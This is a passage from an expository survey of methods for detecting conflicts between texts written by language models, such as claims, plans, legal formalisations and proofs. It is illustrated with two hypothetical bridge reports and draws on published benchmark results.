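| What does the town need before work starts? | A5 alone | A5 and B6a, which both concern work on the bridge |
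| When should the town replace the bridge? | A6 and B6b | A6 and B6a, which both recommend work in 2027 |

Most of the wrong matches would do little harm because a comparator would label them neutral, but the last one is more serious. A town could patch its girders in January 2027 and replace the bridge in December, so a comparator that interprets the claims literally might find no conflict between A6 and B6a. If the program matched each claim with only one other, it would never compare A6 with B6b, and the council would not learn that the reports disagree about when to replace the bridge.

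Pairing also limits false alarms. Two reports with 50 claims each have 50 × 50 = 2,500 possible pairs. If two pairs conflict and a comparator that checks every pair wrongly flags 1% of the others, an engineer would receive about 25 false alarms along with the two real conflicts.

### Recognising a conflict and finding one

Hossain and Karmaker measured the gap between recognising conflicts and finding them, using 4,513 test pairs from their collection of 22,558 pairs of news articles, political texts and peer reviews. They gave 14 open models, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, both texts and asked for every pair of conflicting sentences. Five of the models also took two easier tests. In one, the model saw both texts and a single pair of clauses, and decided whether the clauses conflicted. In the other, it received only the clauses involved in real conflicts and had to match each clause with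 the one it contradicted.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of real conflicts that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | Judging a given pair | Pairing given clauses | Searching both full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
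| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

Gemma-4-31B did best of all 14 models without extra training, but about half of the conflicts it reported were wrong, and it missed nearly half of the real ones. Phi-4-14B was just as good at judging whether a given pair of claims conflicts, but much worse at finding conflicting pairs.

The columns are not equally hard, which exaggerates the gap. Guessing at random on the first test's yes-or-no questions would score around 0.5 if half the pairs were conflicts. The second test is also fairly easy, because an average pair of texts contains only about two conflicts, so there are about four ways to match the clauses. In the full search, the texts average 33 sentences each, which makes about 1,100 possible pairs, so much of the difficulty is in finding the few sentences that matter.

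Training on about 17,000 labelled pairs of texts raised Qwen-3-8B's score on conflicts from 0.23 with its best prompt to 0.51, slightly above the score of the much larger Gemma model. Training on a quarter of the data was enough to reach 0.48. When Hossain and Karmaker left peer reviews out of the training data, the score on peer reviews fell by about 0.05. Someone comparing engineering reports might therefore get most of the benefit of training without labelling any reports, although reports may differ from news more than reviews do.

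The researchers also examined 300 of Gemma's errors by hand, spread evenly over overlaps, conflicts and the clauses unique to each text. In only 6% of them, the model found the right pair but gave it the wrong label. It missed a clause or pair in 22% of cases, matched sentences that were related but not in the required way in another 22%, and linked a sentence to the wrong counterpart in 13%. In one of these wrong links, the model paired pirates' unconditional release of a ship with their earlier ransom demand, although both can be true. The ransom demand actually conflicted with the pirates' statement that they had seized the ship only to protest against illegal fishing. Another 23% were errors of form, such as rewording a sentence instead of copying it, which would not matter to a council.

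Two language models proposed the conflicts in the answer key and three voted on each proposal, so a model that finds a conflict the others overlooked is penalised for it. One person searched 100 pairs of texts for every conflict and found 182; 168 of these were among the 177 in the key. The person sometimes missed valid pairs, particularly when recognising them required going back and forth between the texts. Scored against this person's labels, the trained Qwen model still had about twice the F1 of the untrained one (0.61 against 0.31), so the gain does not come only from learning what the models that wrote the key tend to label as conflicts.

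### Stronger models and human readers

All 14 models were open and fairly small. There is less evidence on larger closed models, and it is somewhat dated, but it points to the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested several models on full research papers in which a human evaluator had identified 13 contradictions. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of these, and they found one. GPT-5 also found five that the evaluator had missed.

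In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), the most precise combination of model and prompt reported 19 contradictions in ten privacy policies, of which five were real. All the combinations together found 18 real contradictions, but only one combination found 15 of them, so a single search evidently misses many.

One way to find more inconsistencies with a single model is to delete the sentences it has flagged and ask again until it reports nothing more. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, tested this on documents of about 38 sentences. Repeated searching, followed by a final call to remove bad candidates, made models better at pointing to the right sentences but gave no clear advantage in detecting whether there was an inconsistency. For two reports,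 it would be safer to keep the flagged sentences and tell the model to look for other pairs. If the program deleted A6 after matching it with the wrong sentence, the model could no longer find A6's conflict with B6b.

People also have trouble finding contradictions. In *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025), reviewers read synthetic legal documents in which a program had planted contradictions, and noticed them in only 43% of cases. When annotators instead judged whether given pairs were contradictions, they agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but judging pairs was clearly easier than searching whole documents. An engineer asked to look for conflicts between two long reports may well miss some.

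### Why similarity search favours agreement

The usual shortcut for pairing claims is to embed every sentence and look up its nearest neighbours in the other text. Hossain and Karmaker tried this with a small embedding model. The right counterpart was the nearest neighbour for 63% of overlaps but only 37% of conflicts, and it was among the nearest five for 92% of overlaps but 80% of conflicts. A detector that checked five neighbours per sentence would therefore never compare a fifth of the conflicting pairs.

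Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, explain why closeness is a poor guide to contradiction. Suppose two differently worded sentences put a town's 2010 population at 1,200, and a third puts it at 1,400. If contradicting sentences had to lie close together, the first two would both lie close to the third, which they contradict, and therefore fairly close to each other. They would then be wrongly marked as contradicting each other.

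One test of whether search can find contradictions used Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, each paraphrased by translating it into German and back. With a paraphrase as the query, the search had to rank the contradicting version above the version the paraphrase came from. Ordinary cosine similarity did this for 1.2% of 3,932 queries.

Their own method adds a measure of clash to the cosine. A trained encoder describes each text by n slots. In slot c, the text has a commitment a_c between 0 and 1, for whether it fills the slot, and a list of numbers v_c for what it fills it with. For a query q and a stored text d,

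clash(q, d) = (1/n) Σ a_c(q) a_c(d) ‖v_c(q) − v_c(d)‖², summed over the slots.

The clash is large when both texts fill a slot with different values, and zero when the values are the same. The cosine finds texts on the same topic, and the clash ranks those that disagree higher. Combining the two raised the success rate to 39.9%, but the agreeing sentence still came first for most queries.

The encoder's values are also a cruder signal than contradiction. Most of the edits changed a number, and the values mainly record which numbers a sentence contains, regardless of size, so 6 and 7 conflict as much as 6 and 90. In the bridge reports, such an encoder might rank a rounded estimate of $6 million as conflicting with A3 as much as the $9.4 million in B3 does.

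The 1.2% understates how well similarity search works on two reports. A report that puts the cost at $9.4 million is unlikely to also contain a paraphrase of A3, so B3 only has to outrank other sentences about replacement or money. The 37% and 80% are better guides because they come from searches in ordinary texts.

### How many comparisons

Comparing two 50-claim reports may not require a similarity search. In tests described below, GPT-5.1 checked 490 pairs in 73 seconds, with ten requests running at a time. At that rate, it could check all 2,500 pairs in a little over six minutes. A collection of 1,700 clauses, such as an organisation's rulebook, has 1,700 × 1,699 / 2 = 1,444,150 pairs, which would take about two and a half days. A council with two reports can therefore check every pair and focus on controlling false alarms, but anyone comparing hundreds of documents needs a good way to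 choose which pairs to check.

### Searching a whole collection

*CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for policies and contracts, where two clauses conflict if no course of action can satisfy both. The program first cuts the documents into sentences and then takes five steps:

1. **Add context.** A language model writes one sentence on what each clause does and whom it applies to, using a summary of the document and the two clauses on either side. For a clause requiring a supervisor to approve "all requests", the added sentence explains that these are requests for vacation leave.
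2. **Retrieve neighbours.** The program embeds each clause together with its added sentence and finds the 50 most similar clauses.
3. **Rerank with an invented contradiction.** A model writes a clause that would contradict the original. Each neighbour's new score is the average of its similarity to the original and its similarity to the invented clause, and the program keeps the best 25.
4. **Screen loosely.** A small, cheap model looks through the remaining pairs in batches and keeps anything that might be a conflict.
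5. **Verify with surrounding text.** A stronger model examines each surviving pair along with the five clauses before and after each of its members, and gives a verdict.

The third step, the most unusual, ranks neighbours by their average similarity to the original claim and an invented contradiction of it. Suppose one neighbour has a similarity of 0.78 to the original and 0.74 to the contradiction, while another has 0.70 and 0.90. The first is closer to the original, but the second ranks higher because its average is 0.80 rather than 0.76. For A3, a model might invent a claim that a new bridge would cost $10 million. Even with the wrong figure, that sentence could resemble B3 more than A3 does.

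As Sami and colleagues tested the steps on 100 personnel policies from a local government and 43 from a university. The counts in the last two rows are for GPT-5.1:

| Step | Measure | Local government | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add context | Conflicts with a counterpart among the nearest 20 | 80% → 81% | 74% → 98% |
| Rerank | Same | 81% → 88% | 98% → 100% |
| Screen | Conflicts kept | 92 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
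| Verify with surrounding text | False alarms | 29 → 5 | 29 → 6 |
| Verify with surrounding text | Conflicts found | 81 → 76 | 43 → 43 |

The local government's 1,755 clauses make about 1.5 million pairs. Retrieval and reranking reduced these to about 31,000, and screening reduced them to 490. Adding context made a large difference to retrieval at the university, where separate rules for different groups of staff use similar wording, and almost none at the local government. Surrounding text was still valuable in both collections because an exception in the next clause often resolves an apparent conflict. The heading "Cars and light vans" would resolve the one in A4. But surrounding text can also lead a model to dismiss a real conflict. Of the 24 local government conflicts that GPT-5.1 missed, 16 had reached the final step, and in most of those the model treated the two clauses as governing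 different situations.

Giving the final model search tools lowered F1 from 0.84 to 0.69 on the local government policies. The researchers suggest that wider searches returned unrelated material that the model could use to explain away a conflict.

### How far to trust the results

The best F1 scores were 0.840 for the local government, 0.869 for the university and 0.921 for a set of 52 confidentiality agreements. Sami and colleagues contrast these with scores of at most 0.340 for NLI models and for prompting a model with whole documents. The whole-document comparison covers only conflicts within a single document. The models found over 90% of these, but more than 86% of the conflicts they reported were false. For NLI, the maximum of 0.340 applies to the confidentiality agreements, where the NLI model had to score every combination itself. When it replaced only the last step of CLASH, it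 scored 0.611 on the local government policies and 0.469 on the university's. These scores are still well below GPT-5.1's, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from supplying good candidate pairs.

The researchers created the conflicts in both policy collections by writing a contradiction of a real clause and inserting it into the same document or another. The reranking step also has a model write a contradiction of a given clause, so it may work better on these conflicts than on ones that arose because two people wrote about the same thing years apart. The count of false alarms is also too low, because it leaves out most wrong pairs that include a clause from a planted conflict. Other people labelled the conflicts in the agreements, but the task there was to compare clauses with a fixed list of 12 statements, which is easier than comparing two reports.

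On the local government policies, the models in the final step found 82% to 94% of the conflicts within a single document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents. The average scores don't show this difference, which matters when comparing two reports.

CLASH found five conflicts that nobody had planted, though nobody knows how many others it missed. Three were in the university's rules and two in US federal personnel policies. In one of the university conflicts, two policies required differently named forms for the same discrimination report.

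*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a simpler pipeline misses in natural text. Of 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, a similarity filter let 84.2% through, and a model judge (GPT-4o mini, an old and small model) recognised 67.4%. Together they would have caught 59.5%. On a different set, in which the researchers had swapped one answer in a passage for another, the filter lost only one conflict in 211, presumably because the rest of the wording was unchanged. The judge missed more, catching 78.7% of the conflicts that reached it. In a typical miss, the passages differed only in one name or number, and the judge mentioned the difference but called it immaterial. Such a judge could miss the conflict between A3 and B3 in the same way.

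The judge's instructions also affected pairing. When the incoming passage grew from one claim to six, the judge still found about 85% of the contradictions. A second judge had to confirm that two passages shared an entity, a period and an attribute but gave incompatible values. Its success rate fell from 86% to 52% because this format limited it to one pair of claims per passage. A judge that receives whole paragraphs should therefore be able to report several pairs, or the program should split the paragraphs first.

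### Conflicts among three or more claims

A program that compares claims in pairs will miss some conflicts, even if it judges every pair correctly. Suppose one report puts construction at $6.2 million and design fees at $1.5 million, and the other says the whole project will cost no more than $7 million. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that arbitrarily large sets of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair is consistent. A detector could catch the conflict in this example by adding up the costs in each report before comparing them, but someone has to anticipate the need to do so.

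## Conflicts between plans and recommendations

The test for contradiction asks whether two claims can both be true. It doesn't work for plans, because instructions such as "Replace the bridge in 2027" are not true or false. In CLASH, Sami and colleagues instead say that two rules conflict if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both.

Two plans conflict only if they apply to the same situation and are not jointly satisfiable, meaning that no one could carry out both in full. "Replace the bridge if the girders fail inspection" and "repair the girders if they pass" don't conflict, because they never apply together. Similarly, a university can have one leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff, because neither policy applies to the other group. But if two policies give final approval of the same request to different officials, the university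 will break one of them whoever decides.

### Incompatible, compatible and alternative plans

Different plans are compatible if they can all be carried out together. As the previous section noted, replacing the bridge in 2027 (A6) is compatible with repairing the girders that year (B6a) if only the dates are considered. But the council has only $7 million. If a new bridge costs $6.2 million, as in Report A, that leaves $0.8 million for repairs, and if it costs $9.4 million, the town can't afford it. A comparator therefore needs the budget, the deadlines and the legal limits as well as the two recommendations.

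The town cannot both replace the bridge in 2027 and put off replacement for ten years (B6b), whatever its budget, but both reports could still be right. If one person advises a traveller to take the train and another advises the bus, both may be right that their route arrives on time. Such plans are alternatives, meaning that each reaches the goal but choosing one excludes the other. The bridge plans would be alternatives if the town's only goal were to keep the crossing open to cars until 2040 and either plan would achieve it.

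Both reports can be right if each claims only that its plan would work, but not if each claims that its plan is the best use of the $7 million. The word "should" in row 6 could mean either, although "best" is the natural reading because the council asked for a recommendation. The council could check by asking each model whether the other report's plan would also meet the town's needs. If both models say yes and neither ranks its own plan higher, the council can choose either plan. If one says that repaired girders would not last ten years, an engineer can check that factual claim.

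A plan also has to work to count as an alternative. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) counts a plan as valid only if every action is possible when it comes up and the final state satisfies the goal. If A5 is right about the bat licence, Report B's plan is invalid as written, because the repairs could not legally begin. Adding a licence application would fix this. The omission is no reason to prefer replacement, which needs the same licence.

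### Facts or aims

The philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). According to an Oxford University Press summary of his argument, scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, but people who agree on all the facts may still be in conflict. Attitudes also determine which facts are relevant. If the town wants to ban heavy lorries from Mill Street anyway, it has little reason to find out whether the bridge can carry them.

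Whether or not a language model has attitudes, its recommendation serves some aim, such as low spending or a short closure, and two reports can serve different aims. The council can find out what drives the bridge plans apart by changing one thing at a time:

1. Give both models the same facts, starting with the cost of a new bridge, and ask for new recommendations. If the recommendations now match, the models had differed over the facts.
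2. If they still differ, also give both models the same aim, such as the lowest total spending by 2057. If they now match, the difference was in the aims.
3. If they still differ, look for an assumption that neither report stated, or a difference in how the models get from facts and aims to a decision.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied models moving through simple grid worlds and found that some failures seemed to come from how a model turned information into action rather than from missing information. Recommendations also vary by chance, so the council should ask for a recommendation several times at each step.

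Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026), in *TruthSplit*, vary the aims, whereas the second step makes them the same. Their program keeps an argument's claim and premises fixed and has a language model assess them from up to three worldviews, such as libertarian or communist. It then sorts the differences into value conflicts, different definitions, different assumptions and different priorities among shared values. In the bridge case, both reports might value safety and low cost but rank them differently. The researchers tested the program on three philosophy students and 52 other people, who mostly found the analysis of differences easy to understand. They did not test whether its explanations were correct.

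A detector also has to identify which statements are recommendations. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a model judge to label the main claim of an online post as a claim of fact, value or policy. A3 is a claim of fact, "Safety matters more than cost" is a claim of value, and A6 is a claim of policy. Only policy claims need to be tested for joint satisfiability.

### Comparing rules exactly

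When a recommendation follows from yes-or-no conditions, a program can find every case in which two versions of the rule lead to different decisions. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, do this for laws. In their invented example, an organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The example law lists two grounds, an expired retention period and a request for erasure, but leaves open whether one is enough or both are necessary.

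Let *b* mean that there is a legal basis, *p* that the period has expired and *e* that the person has requested erasure. One version of the rule treats either ground as enough, and the other requires both:

f_A = b AND NOT (p OR e)

f_B = b AND NOT (p AND e)

Each function is true when the organisation may keep the data. The disagreement function is their exclusive or, f_A XOR f_B, which is true when exactly one of them is true. Without a legal basis, both functions are false and the versions agree. With one, there are four cases:

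| Period expired? | Erasure requested? | f_A | f_B | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Keep | Keep | Yes |
| Yes | No | Delete | Keep | **No** |
| No | Yes | Delete | Keep | **No** |
| Yes | Yes | Delete | Delete | Yes |

The disagreement function therefore simplifies to b AND (p XOR e). A language model can turn either of the two disputed cases into a question that a lawyer can answer without reading the formulas. In the paper's example, the question is whether a hospital may keep a patient's records if it holds them on a legal basis, the retention period expired last month and the patient has not requested erasure.

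Real laws take more work because two models rarely divide a law into the same conditions. Vernie and Grabmair had nine models each write ten provisions of EU law as trees of conditions. Another model call matched conditions that expressed the same concept. The most detailed conditions that two trees shared became the variables for comparing those trees. A solver then searched for combinations of values for these variables that led the trees to different decisions, and reduced each combination to the fewest conditions that force the disagreement.

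This produced 360 pairs of formalisations. The researchers excluded pairs where the comparison covered less than 40% of the two trees, which left 304. About half of these disagreed on at least one case, ranging from 32% of pairs involving Qwen 3.5 to 71% of those involving Gemini 3.1 Pro. The number of disputed cases had little relation to how much structure the two trees shared (the rank correlation with coverage was 0.09).

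Some disagreements reflected real legal disputes. Four formalisations implied that the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police, and four implied that it does not. They differed on how far an exception for law enforcement extends, which legal commentators also dispute. Others came from mistakes. In a case about a gym contract, one model required both of two conditions when either was enough.

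The method cannot detect a mistake that both formalisations share. It also relies on the matching, which Vernie and Grabmair checked for consistency but could not verify for accuracy. If the matching model treated two different conditions as one, the solver would still give exact answers, but they would be based on that incorrect match.

In the bridge example, the disagreement function distinguishes disagreement about rules from disagreement about facts. If both reports follow the rule "replace the bridge if the girders are badly rusted and a new bridge fits the budget", the function is false in every case, and the recommendations differ only because one cost estimate is below $7 million and the other is above it. If Report B's rule also requires that repaired girders would not last ten years, the two rules give different recommendations when the girders are badly rusted, a new bridge fits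 the budget and a repair would last ten years. But many recommendations depend on how large the costs are relative to the risks, and reducing them to yes-or-no conditions would lose much of the reasoning.

### Different actions and different plans

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searches or bookings. Agents leave a record of each action, so their plans can be compared step by step. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) score each pair of actions at the same step as 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. Each step counts for 0.8 times as much as the one before.

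In one of the researchers' examples, an agent books a hotel and then a flight, while a second run books the flight first. Both runs end with the same confirmation, but the first two steps count as contradictions. The score is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, almost three quarters of the maximum of 2.44 for three steps. This score is reasonable for their purpose of measuring whether an agent behaves the same way each time, but it doesn't measure conflict between plans. In a check of their model judge, the judge labelled all 695 pairs of calls to different tools as contradictions.

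*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compares the order of tool calls by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. By this measure, too, the two ways of booking the trip have a similarity of zero. Across 1,140 runs by six models, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details given to the tools, such as search terms and dates. When a model's runs on a task had very similar tool sequences, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Differences in the details did not predict failure, but they matter more in a bridge plan, where "replace in 2027" and "replace in 2037" would be the same tool with a different date.

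A difference at a single step is weaker evidence of meaningful disagreement than differences across whole runs. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and found an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences per question, depending on the model. Agreement on the second action predicted whether the most common answer was right with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The best measure based on whole runs achieved 0.62 to 0.78, although part of that performance reflects the difficulty of the questions.

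Comparing the effects of actions avoids some false alarms. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, treat two actions as equivalent if they change the state of the world in the same way. This test still counts booking the hotel first as different from booking the flight first. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025) uses separate measures for which actions two plans contain, their order, their length and the final state they produce. If two plans differ only in whether the hotel or the flight is booked first, only the measure of order would show a difference.

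Plans can also differ in how finely they divide the work. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) has a separate category for one step that another plan splits into several. For example, "repair the girders" in one plan might correspond to "close a lane, remove the rust and weld on new plates" in another. Comparing the plans by step number would misalign every later step.

Checking whether an action in one plan rules out the other plan is more useful than comparing their first actions. If one agent begins by applying for a bat licence and another by ordering an inspection, either could still go on to repair or replace the bridge. If one begins by demolishing the bridge, repair is no longer possible. Agreement on the first action is also weak evidence that the plans agree, because a plan to repair the bridge and a plan to replace it could both begin with the licence application.

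### Vague plans

"The town should deal with the girders in good time" is compatible with both replacing and repairing them, so a test of joint satisfiability finds no conflict with either report. The less a plan specifies, the fewer conflicts it can have. The same effect appears in the legal formalisations, where 97% of pairs came out as equivalent when the comparison covered less than a fifth of the two trees, because the trees shared too little content to disagree about. A detector should label vague plans "unsettled" rather than "compatible".

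A vague question can also create differences that have little to do with the bridge. In Yagubyan's tests, consistency in the details of tool calls was 0.52 for ambiguous requests and 0.72 for clear ones. If the council asks only what to do about the bridge, one model may plan for the next five years and another for the next fifty. Stating the budget, goal and period in the question removes this source of disagreement.

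If the reports already exist, the council can ask each model for the missing date, cost or responsible office. The model may make up an answer that played no part in the original recommendation, so it helps to ask several times. If the model behind a vague report gives 2027 in one reply and 2035 in the next, the report had no definite date to compare.

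## Same conclusion, different argument: comparing proofs

Two valid proofs of the same theorem never conflict, unlike two plans for the same goal, which can exclude each other. A detector that compares proofs therefore has to check separately whether the texts prove the same statement, whether they use the same argument, and whether any claim in one contradicts a claim in the other. If the statements differ, one model may have misread the question. If only the arguments differ, there is no disagreement. If the claims contradict each other, at least one proof contains an error, because everything in a valid proof follows from the axioms, and consistent axioms do not imply contradictory claims.

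A program can easily report a contradiction between two proofs that don't conflict. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is often written as a proof by contradiction. It supposes that a finite list contains every prime, and so concludes that a certain prime q is on the list. A direct version of the same proof states that q is not on the list. The first claim holds only under a supposition that the proof later refutes, which limits its scope much as the headings in the bridge reports limit the claims about safety. Programs can also be misled when two proofs use the same symbol for different things. For the primes up to 7, one proof might define N as 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211 and another as 7! + 1 = 5,041. "N is prime" is true in the first proof and false in the second, since 5,041 is 71 × 71.

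### The same statement

If two models write their theorems in Lean, having a prover show that each statement implies the other is too weak a test of whether they match. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) explain why in *SemantEq*. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. To show that the first fact implies the second, a prover can prove the second without using the first. The same method works in the other direction, so any two theorems pass the test. A better prover can link more unrelated pairs in this way.

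SemantEq counts two statements as equivalent only if a chain of permitted steps turns each into the other. There are four kinds of step:

- **Rearrangement** changes the logical form but keeps the same basic claims, as when "A and B" becomes "B and A".
- **Rewriting** replaces one expression with another that the library states to be equal or equivalent.
- **A change of variables** adds an unused variable or puts a particular value in place of a general one.
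- **Weakening** removes content, for example by dropping half of an "and" or adding a condition.

The last two can lose information. For example, "Every number in the set is even" leads to "the number 8 in the set is even", but no chain leads back. SemantEq therefore requires a chain in each direction.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 511 pairs of formal statements, of which they judged 407 equivalent and 104 not. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote proofs in both directions for each pair, using four prompts. With two of the prompts, Lean accepted the proofs in both directions for 43 and 45 of the non-equivalent pairs. An auditing program then rejected any proof that went beyond the permitted steps, apart from a few exceptions that it recorded. With the best prompt, the program certified 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones.

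The auditor's record of zero wrong acceptances is weaker evidence than it looks. All 104 pairs were originally labelled equivalent, and Li and colleagues changed the labels after a review. They reviewed 88 of the pairs because their own programs had not accepted them in both directions, so a non-equivalent pair that the auditor wrongly accepted could easily have kept its old label. The evidence is better for the team's other program, which searches for chains without a language model. It accepted none of 832 pairs that the benchmark's own annotators had labelled non-equivalent, while an earlier program, BEq+, accepted eight. But it also accepted only about half of the pairs that those annotators had labelled equivalent.

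Two statements can be equivalent even if the auditor fails to certify them. The auditor missed 77 equivalent pairs, and for 57 of them it refused a proof that Lean had accepted. A detector should label uncertified pairs "unsettled". A certificate in one direction is still useful because it shows which statement is at least as strong. The auditor issued one for 67 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. These pairs resemble the two opening dates in the bridge reports, where one date is more specific than the other.

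### The same argument

A theorem can have many proofs. One catalogue lists more than two hundred for quadratic reciprocity, a result in number theory. A detector that treated every new argument as a disagreement would flag nearly all of them. In logic, the question of when two proofs are the same is called the identity-of-proofs problem. David Hilbert drafted a version of it for his 1900 list of problems but left it out. One classical answer is to remove the detours from each proof, such as a lemma used only once, and to call two proofs identical if the resulting normal forms match.

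This gives only a yes or a no. Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, instead measures distance. He defines 19 measures in six families and tests them on five formal proofs that the primes are infinite:

- **Euclid.** Multiply all the primes on a supposedly complete list and add 1. The smallest prime factor of the result must be on the list, so it divides both the product and the product plus 1, which is impossible.
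- **Euclid with a lemma.** The same argument, with most of the work moved into a lemma.
- **Euclid in finer steps.** The same argument, with one step spelled out.
- **Goldbach.** No two of the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on (each of the form 2^(2^i) + 1) share a prime factor. The first k + 1 of them therefore need k + 1 different primes, which is more than a list of k primes can supply.
- **Furstenberg.** Call a set of whole numbers open if each of its members lies in an endless arithmetic progression inside the set, and closed if the numbers outside it form an open set. The multiples of any prime form a closed set. If there were finitely many primes, their multiples together would also form a closed set, containing everything except 1 and −1. The set {1, −1} would then be open, but it is too small to contain a progression.

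The table shows how similar each proof is to Euclid's according to one measure from each family, where 1 means identical:

| Family | What the measure compares | Euclid with a lemma | Euclid in finer steps | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Symbols in the formal proof | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Structural | Links between the theorem and the lemmas | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
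| Dependency and resource | Everything the proof relies on, directly or indirectly | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Semantic | The missing prime that the proof produces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Information-theoretic | How well the informal texts compress together | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Higher-categorical | Simplification steps needed to make the proofs identical | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

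Moving part of Euclid's proof into a lemma changes the symbols as much as switching to Furstenberg's proof does. The dependency measure gives the order most mathematicians would probably expect, with Furstenberg's proof furthest from Euclid's because it relies on facts about open and closed sets that Euclid's never uses.

The semantic measure treats Furstenberg's proof as identical to Euclid's. It runs each proof as a program that takes a finite list of primes and returns a prime missing from the list. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's proof returns 211. In Furstenberg's proof, if the set {1, −1} were open, it would have to contain a progression through 1 with a step of 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. The next number in that progression is 211, which has no factor on the list, so the proof also returns 211. The two proofs gave the same prime for all 1,024 lists that Nikolaou tried. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7,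 Goldbach's proof returns 17, the first Fermat number with a prime factor that is not on the list.

However, the match depends on which number the program takes from the progression. Furstenberg's argument needs a large one but does not specify which. If the program skips the next number and takes the one after it, the list 2, 3 produces 13 instead of 7, and the similarity to Euclid's proof falls from 1 to 0. Nikolaou considers the next number the natural choice, and a mathematician had already shown by hand in 2009 that Furstenberg's argument implicitly contains Euclid's.

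Two people could agree on what each proof cites and computes but still argue about whether the two are "the same proof". By Chalmers's test, that dispute would probably be merely verbal. Nikolaou recommends reporting a profile of several measures instead of a single distance, which avoids the dispute.

Nikolaou repeated the study in Lean with 19 proofs of three theorems. Dependency measures again did best on average, but some individual results were odd. Among the proofs that there are infinitely many primes, Furstenberg's had a similarity of 0.70 to Euclid's, almost the same as the 0.71 for a version of Euclid's argument written in finer steps. A short proof that cites Mathlib's version of Euclid's theorem scored only 0.66, below Goldbach's 0.88, because the measure counts citing an argument and spelling it out as different. No two differently written versions of an argument had the same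 normal form. The expected order of the proofs is Nikolaou's own judgement, and he has prepared a survey that would check it against mathematicians' ratings.

Dependencies can also show that two proofs are less independent than they look. One of the Lean proofs derives the infinitude of the primes from a theorem about the sum of their reciprocals. Mathlib's proof of that theorem relies on Euclid's result through a chain of nine citations. The new proof would therefore fail if Euclid's did, though it is not circular, because Euclid's proof does not depend on it. This matters most for proofs that no machine has checked, because two independent arguments are better evidence for a theorem than two that share a weak step.

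A dispute from September 2026 shows why it helps to separate the questions. Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with several AI models, had proved that solutions of the Euler equations for fluid flow can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced a similar result without the external force, and people argued publicly about whether one effort had built on the other. The two theorems are different statements, as Nikolaou points out, and they don't contradict each other. Both sides trace their strategy to earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, though OpenAI says its proof differs. Nikolaou could not measure the distance between the proofs because the Lean code for the first was not available. A large distance would be evidence of independence, but a small one could come from either copying or the shared source.

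In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Nikolaou suggests asking whether both proofs contain the same algorithm. According to *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026), both proofs establish the same stronger result about counting a problem's solutions, and both give explicit algorithms, so the algorithms can be compared.

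### Lining up informal proofs

Informal proofs do not come with a machine-readable list of everything they rely on. ProofDiff, which Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) describe in *ProofDiff*, reconstructs part of that structure with a mix of fixed rules and language models:

1. It divides each document into nodes, such as definitions, theorems and proof steps, and ties each node to the passage it came from.
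2. It links the nodes within a document to form an argument map. A link records that one node proves another, uses its result, applies its definition or only provides context.
3. It proposes candidate alignments between the two maps, each with a reason and a confidence score from 0 to 1. A candidate can match one node with several, in case one proof takes a single step where the other takes three.
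4. Human reviewers can then correct the maps and the alignments.

Tsafrir and colleagues demonstrated the system on four pairs of short proofs written by AI models. Their figures show only candidates with a confidence of at least 0.75:

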